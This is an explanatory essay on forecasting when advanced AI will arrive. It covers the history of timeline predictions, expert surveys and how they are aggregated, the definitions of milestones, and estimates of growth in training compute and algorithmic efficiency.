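# Measuring AI progress to forecast when advanced AI will arrive

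## Who forecasts AI timelines, and how the practice began

AI timeline forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing AI research without human help. The forecast is called a *timeline*. Ideally it is a probability distribution over dates, but people often give only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached the milestone. A handful of small research groups do much of this forecasting. They measure how fast AI has improved and extrapolate the trend to estimate a date.

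People who plan for the risks of advanced AI want to know when it will arrive because safety research takes years to produce results and a regulator takes years to set up. A government that expects AI to match its best scientists in thirty years could train a generation of specialists, but if it expects this in three years, it has to make do with the staff and laws it already has. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda based on structured rounds of expert opinion, starts from this need and says that little work existed and that nobody had published an objective overview of the field.

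Six years later, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the American research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They cite wargames from 2024 in which the players' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. They also warn that a date alone is of limited use. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance does not tell an official whether a given policy would change that chance.

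### The four parts of a forecast

A forecast built on measurement has an event, an indicator, a trend and a threshold. The forecaster wants to predict when the event will happen. The indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly and treats as a sign of AI progress. The trend is a rule for how the indicator changes over time, and the threshold is the value at which the forecaster assumes the event has happened.

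Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 wanted to know when AI could carry out a software project that takes a person a working week. A natural indicator for this event is the *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation group METR of the task length, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Sarma and colleagues give a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. They also report a trend, with the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the threshold is 40 hours, the horizon has to double three times from 5 hours. At that rate, this would take 21 months from November 2025, which gives a forecast of August 2027.

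The forecast in this example depends heavily on the seven-month *doubling time*, the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. With a doubling time of four months, the forecast would be November 2026. Raising the threshold from a week of work (40 hours) to a month (160 hours) quadruples the requirement but adds only two doublings, or 14 months at seven months each. The weakest point is usually the link between indicator and event, which a more careful trend estimate cannot fix. A model that succeeds half the time on 40-hour test tasks may still be a poor choice for a real week-long project.

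Other forecasters start from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One well-known example, MMLU, has questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. Many later models scored in the high 80s, too close together for the test to distinguish them. Forecasters call this *saturation*, and it is the usual reason a benchmark stops being useful.

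*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need about ten years to train GPT-3 and over 600 to train GPT-4. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln *g* months. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so it has doubled every five to six months.

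### Early predictions, and a review with a mistake in it

People predicted the arrival of AI long before they had anything to measure. In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that machines would pass his conversation test 30% of the time by 2000. Some people around the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, expected quick success. Sarma and colleagues point out that most of the optimism came from a few prominent people, and that others, including Claude Shannon, were more cautious. Later, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil argued that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the brain's processing power.

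Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined whether such predictions were any good. They used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor had given a range. The resulting years varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common.

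The predictions did show one pattern. About a third of those that the two classed as expert (21 of 62) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. A prediction in that range is near enough to make the predictor's work look relevant, but it won't be proved wrong soon. They also tested the folk theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

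Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, was wrong, or at least they had not shown it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was reached, in which "expert authority" was one of eight answers. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by type of predictor, 54% of those from AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The data are very sparse, but the groups do look different. The predictions still disagree widely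 after the correction, and some of the clustering remains.

The correction has not spread as widely as the original claim. Sarma and colleagues repeat the claim without comment. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their survey, and the human authors then checked every reference against its source. That kind of check can catch invented citations but not errors in the sources themselves.

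### From opinions to measurements

Katja Grace had already taken a different approach while visiting MIRI. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) used records of how fast software had improved, rather than people's expectations, in areas with long histories, including chess, Go, factoring large numbers and some forms of machine learning. Grace took the total improvement and subtracted a rough estimate of what faster hardware had contributed. Chess programs, for instance, had gained around 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for four decades. About half of that gain came from hardware, though she called estimates of the share very noisy.

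Across the six areas, better algorithms had brought gains 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, so someone who tracked only the speed of computers would have missed between a third and a half of the progress. Grace also found that improvement was fairly smooth from year to year, which makes it easier to extrapolate. She warned, however, that qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than the vaguer ones people care about, particularly when researchers use the measurements to guide their work. For example, a speech recogniser's error rate on a standard recording is easier to track than the range of noisy rooms in which it works.

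In 2014 Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts to gather evidence on questions such as when human-level AI will arrive and how much warning there will be.

Two broader measurement projects followed in 2017. Eckersley and Nasser (2017), working at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, merged Grace's data with other collections in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* and plotted scores on dozens of tests, from image recognition to Atari games. EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start to engage with on legal, political and safety grounds. The tracker lasted less than a year. The AI Index, a project of Stanford's long-running study of AI, has lasted longer. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) covers conference attendance and venture capital as well as technical performance, and new editions have come out in most years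 since. Of the four parts, both projects supplied indicators and past trends but left the event and the threshold to others, and neither set out to produce dates.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, connected AI forecasting to policy. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance*, opens its list of research topics with the "technical landscape", and the first question there is whether progress will be rapid and broad. In a later talk, Dafoe (2019) divided this topic into measuring inputs and capabilities, modelling progress, and forecasting. Studying trends in AI ability thus became part of the groundwork for rules on AI.

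### The groups at work today

Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, funded EFF's tracker and AI Impacts, and its own staff wrote long forecasting reports. The most influential was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute needed for advanced AI by comparison with brains and evolution.

In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson deliberately ignored the technical details, treated the history of AI as a series of failed attempts, and asked how likely the next one was to succeed. The simplest version of this method is Laplace's rule, which says that after *n* failures, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as one failure gives 1 in 67 for 2021, or about 1.5%. The results depend heavily on what counts as a try. Davidson's central estimates fall around the middle of the century under the base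 assumptions, and as early as the 2030s if the number of tries increases with computation.

Epoch AI keeps the field's main public records of training compute, hardware and costs, and other forecasters build on its numbers. It also makes benchmarks, and one of them, a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, has damaged its reputation for independence. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues recount that the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

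METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists three lines of work: risk assessment, capabilities and the monitoring of AI behaviour. The results are meant to help companies manage risk and governments track it. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release and reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. It asks for donations, and in late 2025 it said that each line of work could use about $5 million for the following year. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks used to measure the time horizon as "nearly saturated", so its staff had to start designing longer ones.

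The AI Futures Project combines measurements into dated forecasts and scenarios. Its best-known members are Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions. It published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 and has since published a forecasting model, a grading of its earlier predictions and regular timeline updates. Its readers now include legislators, and Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026.

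AI Impacts, which began the tradition, has shrunk. It had four full-time staff in October 2023 and now lists Grace as its only researcher. The grants it had received by July 2022 were small for work that philanthropists and policymakers are supposed to rely on. The EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)* page lists more than $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its largest backer, more than $180,000 from Open Philanthropy, and $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds.

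### How the community works

People who forecast AI timelines publish probabilities for events, sometimes on questions that a university scientist would decline to comment on. The policy researcher Miles Brundage published specific forecasts in early 2017 and then scored them. He preferred short-term forecasts because they show fairly soon whether the forecaster is any good. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, combines its members' probabilities by trimming the extremes and taking the geometric mean of the odds. In January 2023 this gave about a 28% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030.

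Much of the literature consists of blog and forum posts. Cotra's report circulated as a draft on the forum LessWrong, where critics responded publicly. Forecasters also often publish models that readers can adjust. Epoch's "Direct Approach" model, for example, has settings for investment growth, hardware efficiency, algorithmic progress and the compute required. A reader who thinks one of these is too optimistic can change it and see how far the date moves. This is an advantage over an expert's bare opinion, because two people whose forecasts differ by ten years can find the assumption they disagree about.

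Finally, forecasters publish dated revisions. In 2022 Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a dated note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be years earlier than the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates, and many readers had taken the year in the title for a median.

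These habits make the work fast and easy to inspect, but don't guarantee that anyone will inspect it. Grace could find the 2012 error because the data were public, but only did so four years later. Sarma and colleagues found that single teams or individuals had built most of the influential models, and that nobody had systematically tried to reproduce them. They also worry that forecasters and AI companies share social circles and so may make the same mistakes.

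### The range of methods in 2026

The RAND survey sorts current quantitative methods into four families. The table gives the dates it reports for each as of early 2026.

| Method | How it works | Reported date | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Ask AI researchers for probabilities | 2047 (survey of 2023) | Answers shift with the wording |
| Crowd forecasts and prediction markets | Pool many forecasters and reward accuracy | About 2033 (Metaculus, a forecasting site) | Long waits before anyone can be proved right |
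| Compute-based models | Project when available compute will reach an estimated requirement | About 2040 (Cotra's 2022 update); about 2033 (Epoch's Direct Approach) | Estimates of the requirement differ by orders of magnitude |
| Trend extrapolation | Extend a measured series | Week-long projects between late 2026 and the late 2020s | Cannot foresee a breakthrough or a plateau |

Sarma and colleagues rate the forecasts' general movement toward earlier dates as a robust signal, along with growth in compute and investment, and give their lowest rating to any specific year. The forecasts in the rows differ partly because they refer to different events. The surveyed researchers estimated when machines would outperform humans at every task. Metaculus needs criteria that somebody can check, and the ones it chose are easier to meet.

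## Defining the event and asking experts when it will come

Anyone who forecasts that AI will "arrive" in 2030 has to say what will have happened by then. The word can mean that AI can do the work, that employers use it to do the work, or that society has changed as a result, and many years could pass between these. Sarma and colleagues think this ambiguity explains much of the disagreement among forecasters, but not all of it. People with the same training, employer and data still often reach very different conclusions.

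### Six milestones

The terms high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour come from the AI Impacts surveys, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives their definitions. Many writers use *transformative AI* loosely, for AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee made the term more precise in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) by asking what share of paid human tasks AI could do. The Automated Coder is a milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The Superhuman AI Researcher is the main milestone in the group's November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "minimal AGI".

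| Milestone | What would count as having happened | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Nobody directly, since someone would have to test machines on every task |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Nobody directly, since people may go on doing jobs that machines could do |
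| Transformative AI (as a share of tasks) | AI can do, say, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are now paid for | Economists, by testing AI on a sample of tasks |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Managers inside the company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Research leaders inside the company |
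| Minimal AGI | An artificial agent can do the kinds of mental work that people can typically do | Any tester with access, by looking for ordinary mental tasks at which it fails |

The word "every" makes the top two milestones extremely demanding. If machines could do all office work but could not wire a house, neither milestone would have been reached. A slightly lower bar can bring the forecast date forward by decades. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and the median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years, so the rise from 90% to 99% was expected to take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%.

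The two AI Futures Project milestones avoid this problem because they are defined by what a company would choose. An Automated Coder only has to be worth more to the company than its human engineers, even if it can't match them at every part of their job. But no company is likely to actually make such a choice, so someone has to judge what it would do, and outsiders are badly placed to do that. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 researchers from AI companies and universities. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The public might not learn that one of these milestones has passed until months later, or might have to rely on a company with reasons to exaggerate or stay quiet.

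The dates vary widely, as do the definitions. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They based this forecast mainly on new measurements of how fast AI was improving. In the largest AI Impacts survey, the forecast date for full automation of labour was 2116.

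### One event in two wordings

AI Impacts ran that survey in October 2023. Grace and colleagues received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI research venues. They had run a very similar survey in 2022, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the original 2016 survey. The dates below are the years when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

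| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

In every survey, the forecast date for full automation is more than sixty years after the one for HLMI. This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation should be automatable. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents probably don't explain the gap.

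Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a long delay. But the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", as did the HLMI question. Some respondents may have overlooked this instruction.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question on full automation came after several questions about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. I am speculating, but someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date.

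A separate question gives some reason to prefer the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. Extending those rates gave a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years of the direct HLMI forecast than to the 93 years for full automation.

Press coverage seldom mentions the conflict. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found that the HLMI date had spread far more widely than the other one. The claim that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" leaves out the other date.

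The trend over time is easier to trust, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical from survey to survey. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2022 paper by other researchers that shares its main title with the 2020 research agenda, is consistent with the small change before 2022. It reports a date of 2060 from 524 researchers who answered in late 2019. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and the subtitle of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

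### How three answers become a date

No respondent wrote down "2047". Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues turned these into a date in three steps. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing the probability that the milestone has happened by each year. They then averaged the curves. With *n* respondents and *Fᵢ*(*t*) as the probability that respondent *i* gives for year *t*, the combined forecast is

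*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *Fₙ*(*t*)) / *n*

The published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. It does not follow that half the researchers expect HLMI by then.

The answers depend heavily on how respondents are asked for the three pairs. Half were given *fixed probabilities* and asked in how many years the chance would be 10%, 50% and 90%. The others were given *fixed years* and asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats concern the same beliefs, yet the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. One possible reason is that people take the years offered as a hint about the sensible range. The published figure combines the two formats, so it depends partly on the decision to give each format to half the sample.

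Fitting the curves causes less trouble. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so cannot always pass through three points. Adamczewski found some bad individual fits. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%, or odds of several thousand to 1 instead of 9 to 1. But using curves that pass through all three points barely changes the combined result.

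The choice of average strongly affects the combined forecast. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 5%, 20% and 95%. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%. Taking the mean of the years instead of the probabilities would be uninformative, because a few people gave enormous numbers. Among people asked in how many years full automation would have a 50% chance of happening, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

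Adamczewski prefers to take the median of the probabilities, though he has very low confidence that this is an improvement, and he combines the questions on tasks and occupations. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same data can therefore support 2047, 2073 or 2116 as the expert date. He recommends reporting a range and how much respondents disagree. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

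### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If people who expect AI soon are more likely to answer, the survey's forecast will be too early. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace argues that this effect is small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid, which gave people with no strong views a reason to take part. Of those who started, 95% finished. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

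AI Impacts did find one relevant bias, in the opposite direction. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected HLMI sooner, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Grace is defending her own survey here, but the checks are specific and the anonymised data are public.

Whom a survey invites can matter more than who replies. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, makes this point in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) about an earlier survey with 170 respondents. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, whose participants might well expect such AI early. Only 29 came from a list of the most cited AI researchers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in their own sample that people at a conference on human-level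 AI gave earlier dates than those at the two general conferences.

Experts' forecasts also vary by employer. In the 2025 interviews, university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Company staff see new systems early and use them heavily. But they also chose to work there, and many would gain financially from the company's success, so it is hard to say how much of the gap reflects better information.

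### Panels and forecasting platforms

Surveys run every year or so go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has tried to fix this with a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three rounds of the panel, known as LEAP, which began in June 2025. LEAP includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in forecasting geopolitical events. Experts explained their reasoning in writing and spent a median of 44 minutes on each round, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts survey.

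In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The institute will count AGI as having arrived if more than half the panel agrees that it has. This gives the question a clear answer, but it also means that panellists are partly forecasting one another's opinions.

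The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50% = 40%. They gave a 75% chance that AGI arrives before 2065 if it arrives before 2100, which is 60% overall, so their overall forecast reaches 50% around 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but leaving out the condition can make the forecast look about seven years earlier.

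An earlier LEAP question caused similar confusion. The institute had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised this presentation. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would also answer 23%. The institute later corrected its report, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

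Metaculus instead writes detailed rules for deciding when an event has happened. Its main AGI question requires a single system to pass a long conversation test with judges who are trying to expose it as an AI, assemble a model car from instructions, and reach set scores on knowledge and programming benchmarks. A system could meet these criteria and still be unable to do most jobs. It could also transform office work long before it could assemble the model car. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median forecast moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

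People who volunteer to forecast AI also tend to give early dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the results of a survey on AI progress in 2025. The median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. This version of HLMI leaves out physical work, including some of the hardest tasks.

Forecast dates have continued to change since the LEAP round in the spring. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects forecasts revised after METR's November report of faster progress at Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many others remained sceptical. LEAP's date of 2050 predates that report, so it does not take it into account.

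### What opinion adds to a measured trend

Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. People who train models know which methods are working and which problems remain hard. But when advanced AI arrives also depends on investment, chip supply and regulation, which few of these researchers study. Their daily work also gives them little practice at estimating the probability of distant events and checking whether they were right.

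Superforecasters have practice at forecasting but usually know less about AI, and so far their practice has not given them an obvious advantage. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress by more than AI experts had. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none looked especially reliable.

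A larger sample would not remove the effects of wording. Averaging many guesses cancels errors that point in different directions, which is why a crowd's average can be more accurate than most of its members' guesses. But it does not cancel errors that the members share, such as those caused by the wording of a question. Asking 20,000 researchers instead of 2,778 would have made the 2047 and 2116 figures more precise, but it would not have brought them closer together.

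Forecasting a date from a trend requires some judgement about what the trend means. A graph of test scores does not show which score would let a company replace its researchers, or whether a chip shortage will slow progress. People have to judge both, and Grace argues that policymakers rely on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down.

Expert judgement is probably most useful when the question is narrow and tied to a measurement. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up given each of several hypothetical results on tests of AI research ability. Such answers help forecasters choose a threshold, and they become easier to check as real test results come in.

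## Measuring the inputs: computing power and algorithmic efficiency

Forecasters who want firmer evidence than opinion can measure the inputs to AI models. Developers improve their models partly by using more computing power and partly by using it more efficiently, and researchers have estimated growth rates for both. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall growth rate of the resources behind AI. Forecasting a date also requires knowing how much of these resources advanced AI would need, which nobody has measured.

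### Estimating training compute

A language model reads text in *tokens*, pieces that are usually a little shorter than a word, and learns by adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the adjustment. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, training compute is therefore roughly

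*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so *C* ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

If the developer keeps the model's size secret, an outsider can work from the hardware instead:

*C* ≈ number of chips × running time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually reach, which is well below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. They would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 110 times as many as were used to train GPT-3. Utilisation is usually a guess. The total would be 2.6 × 10²⁵ at 30% and 4.3 × 10²⁵ at 50%, but errors of this size matter little when training compute grows several-fold every year.

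### How fast it grows, and what could slow it

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The largest training run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Most of this growth comes from spending. Training costs rise about 3.5× a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.5× as much performance as it did the year before. Together, these imply growth of about 5.2× a year, close to the measured rate, although the chip figure covers only the years since 2023. If training costs keep rising 3.5× a year and a training run costs $1 billion today, its counterpart in four years would cost about $150 billion.

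The supply of chips may limit the growth of training compute before money does. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, much more slowly than training compute, so the leading developers can maintain their current pace only by using a larger share of the world's chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that they can keep increasing their share for a few years. After that, growth in their training compute would depend on total chip production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes.

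Electricity supply limits how much computing capacity a developer can put on one site. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and one of that size takes around two years to build. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta plans for its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028, which is only 2.5 times as much after more than a year.

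Developers have also been making their training runs longer, by about 1.4× a year. Runs longer than about nine months make little sense, because a developer who waited could start with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster. Epoch still thinks the overall trends will probably continue through 2030.

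Training compute is becoming harder to track because frontier developers now seldom disclose it, or the model sizes and token counts needed to calculate it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) had no compute estimate for any closed model from 2026 in its sample. Someone has probably trained a larger model than Grok 4 since its release in July 2025, but outsiders can't say how much larger.

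### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured it for image recognition by retraining well-known models until each one matched AlexNet, the best system of 2012. Matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

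Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for language models using mostly published results. They analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known sizes, datasets and dates. Their measure of performance was the *loss*, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. They started from a *scaling law*, a formula for how the loss falls as the model and its dataset grow:

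*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

Here *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. Ho and colleagues then added the date. They assumed that better methods work like a steadily growing multiplier on *N* and *D*, so that a model from 2023 performs like a larger one from 2012 that had read more text. The fit gives the time in which the multiplier on model size doubles (*T*ₙ) and the time for the multiplier on data (*T*ᴅ). Since compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, the doubling time for compute follows from

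1 / *T* = 1 / *T*ₙ + 1 / *T*ᴅ

For example, if better methods doubled the effective model size every 20 months and the effective data every 15 months, they would halve the compute requirement every 8.6 months. The actual estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14, so the requirement fell by a factor of nearly 3 each year. The estimate covers only *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, not the later *post-training* that teaches it to follow instructions or reason at length.

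Anson Ho has since reviewed this estimate and its successors in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, where he criticizes his own work. With updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5× and 64× a year. The estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Parker Whitfill, another researcher, pointed out is false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the effects of the two can't easily be separated in the fit, and the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

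A simpler method is to pick a level of ability and see how much less compute later models needed to reach it. Few models have both a published compute estimate and comparable scores, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

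Most 2025 estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency fell between 3× and 20× a year. Whitfill and two colleagues found 3×, and Aaron Scher's median was 16×. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a scale that combines many benchmarks and estimated about 6×, with a range of 1× to 50×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about 4× from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2026 Ho estimated about 10× including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, but said his number could easily change.

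### Gains that appear only at scale

If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold each year, it would grow a million-fold in six years. Ho finds this hard to believe because DeepSeek-V3 does not look that different from GPT-2, which is almost six years older.

The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to look for the missing gains. They took a small modern model, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the changes made less than a 2× difference. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9× gain, well short of the 21.7× product of their separate gains, so their effects partly overlap.

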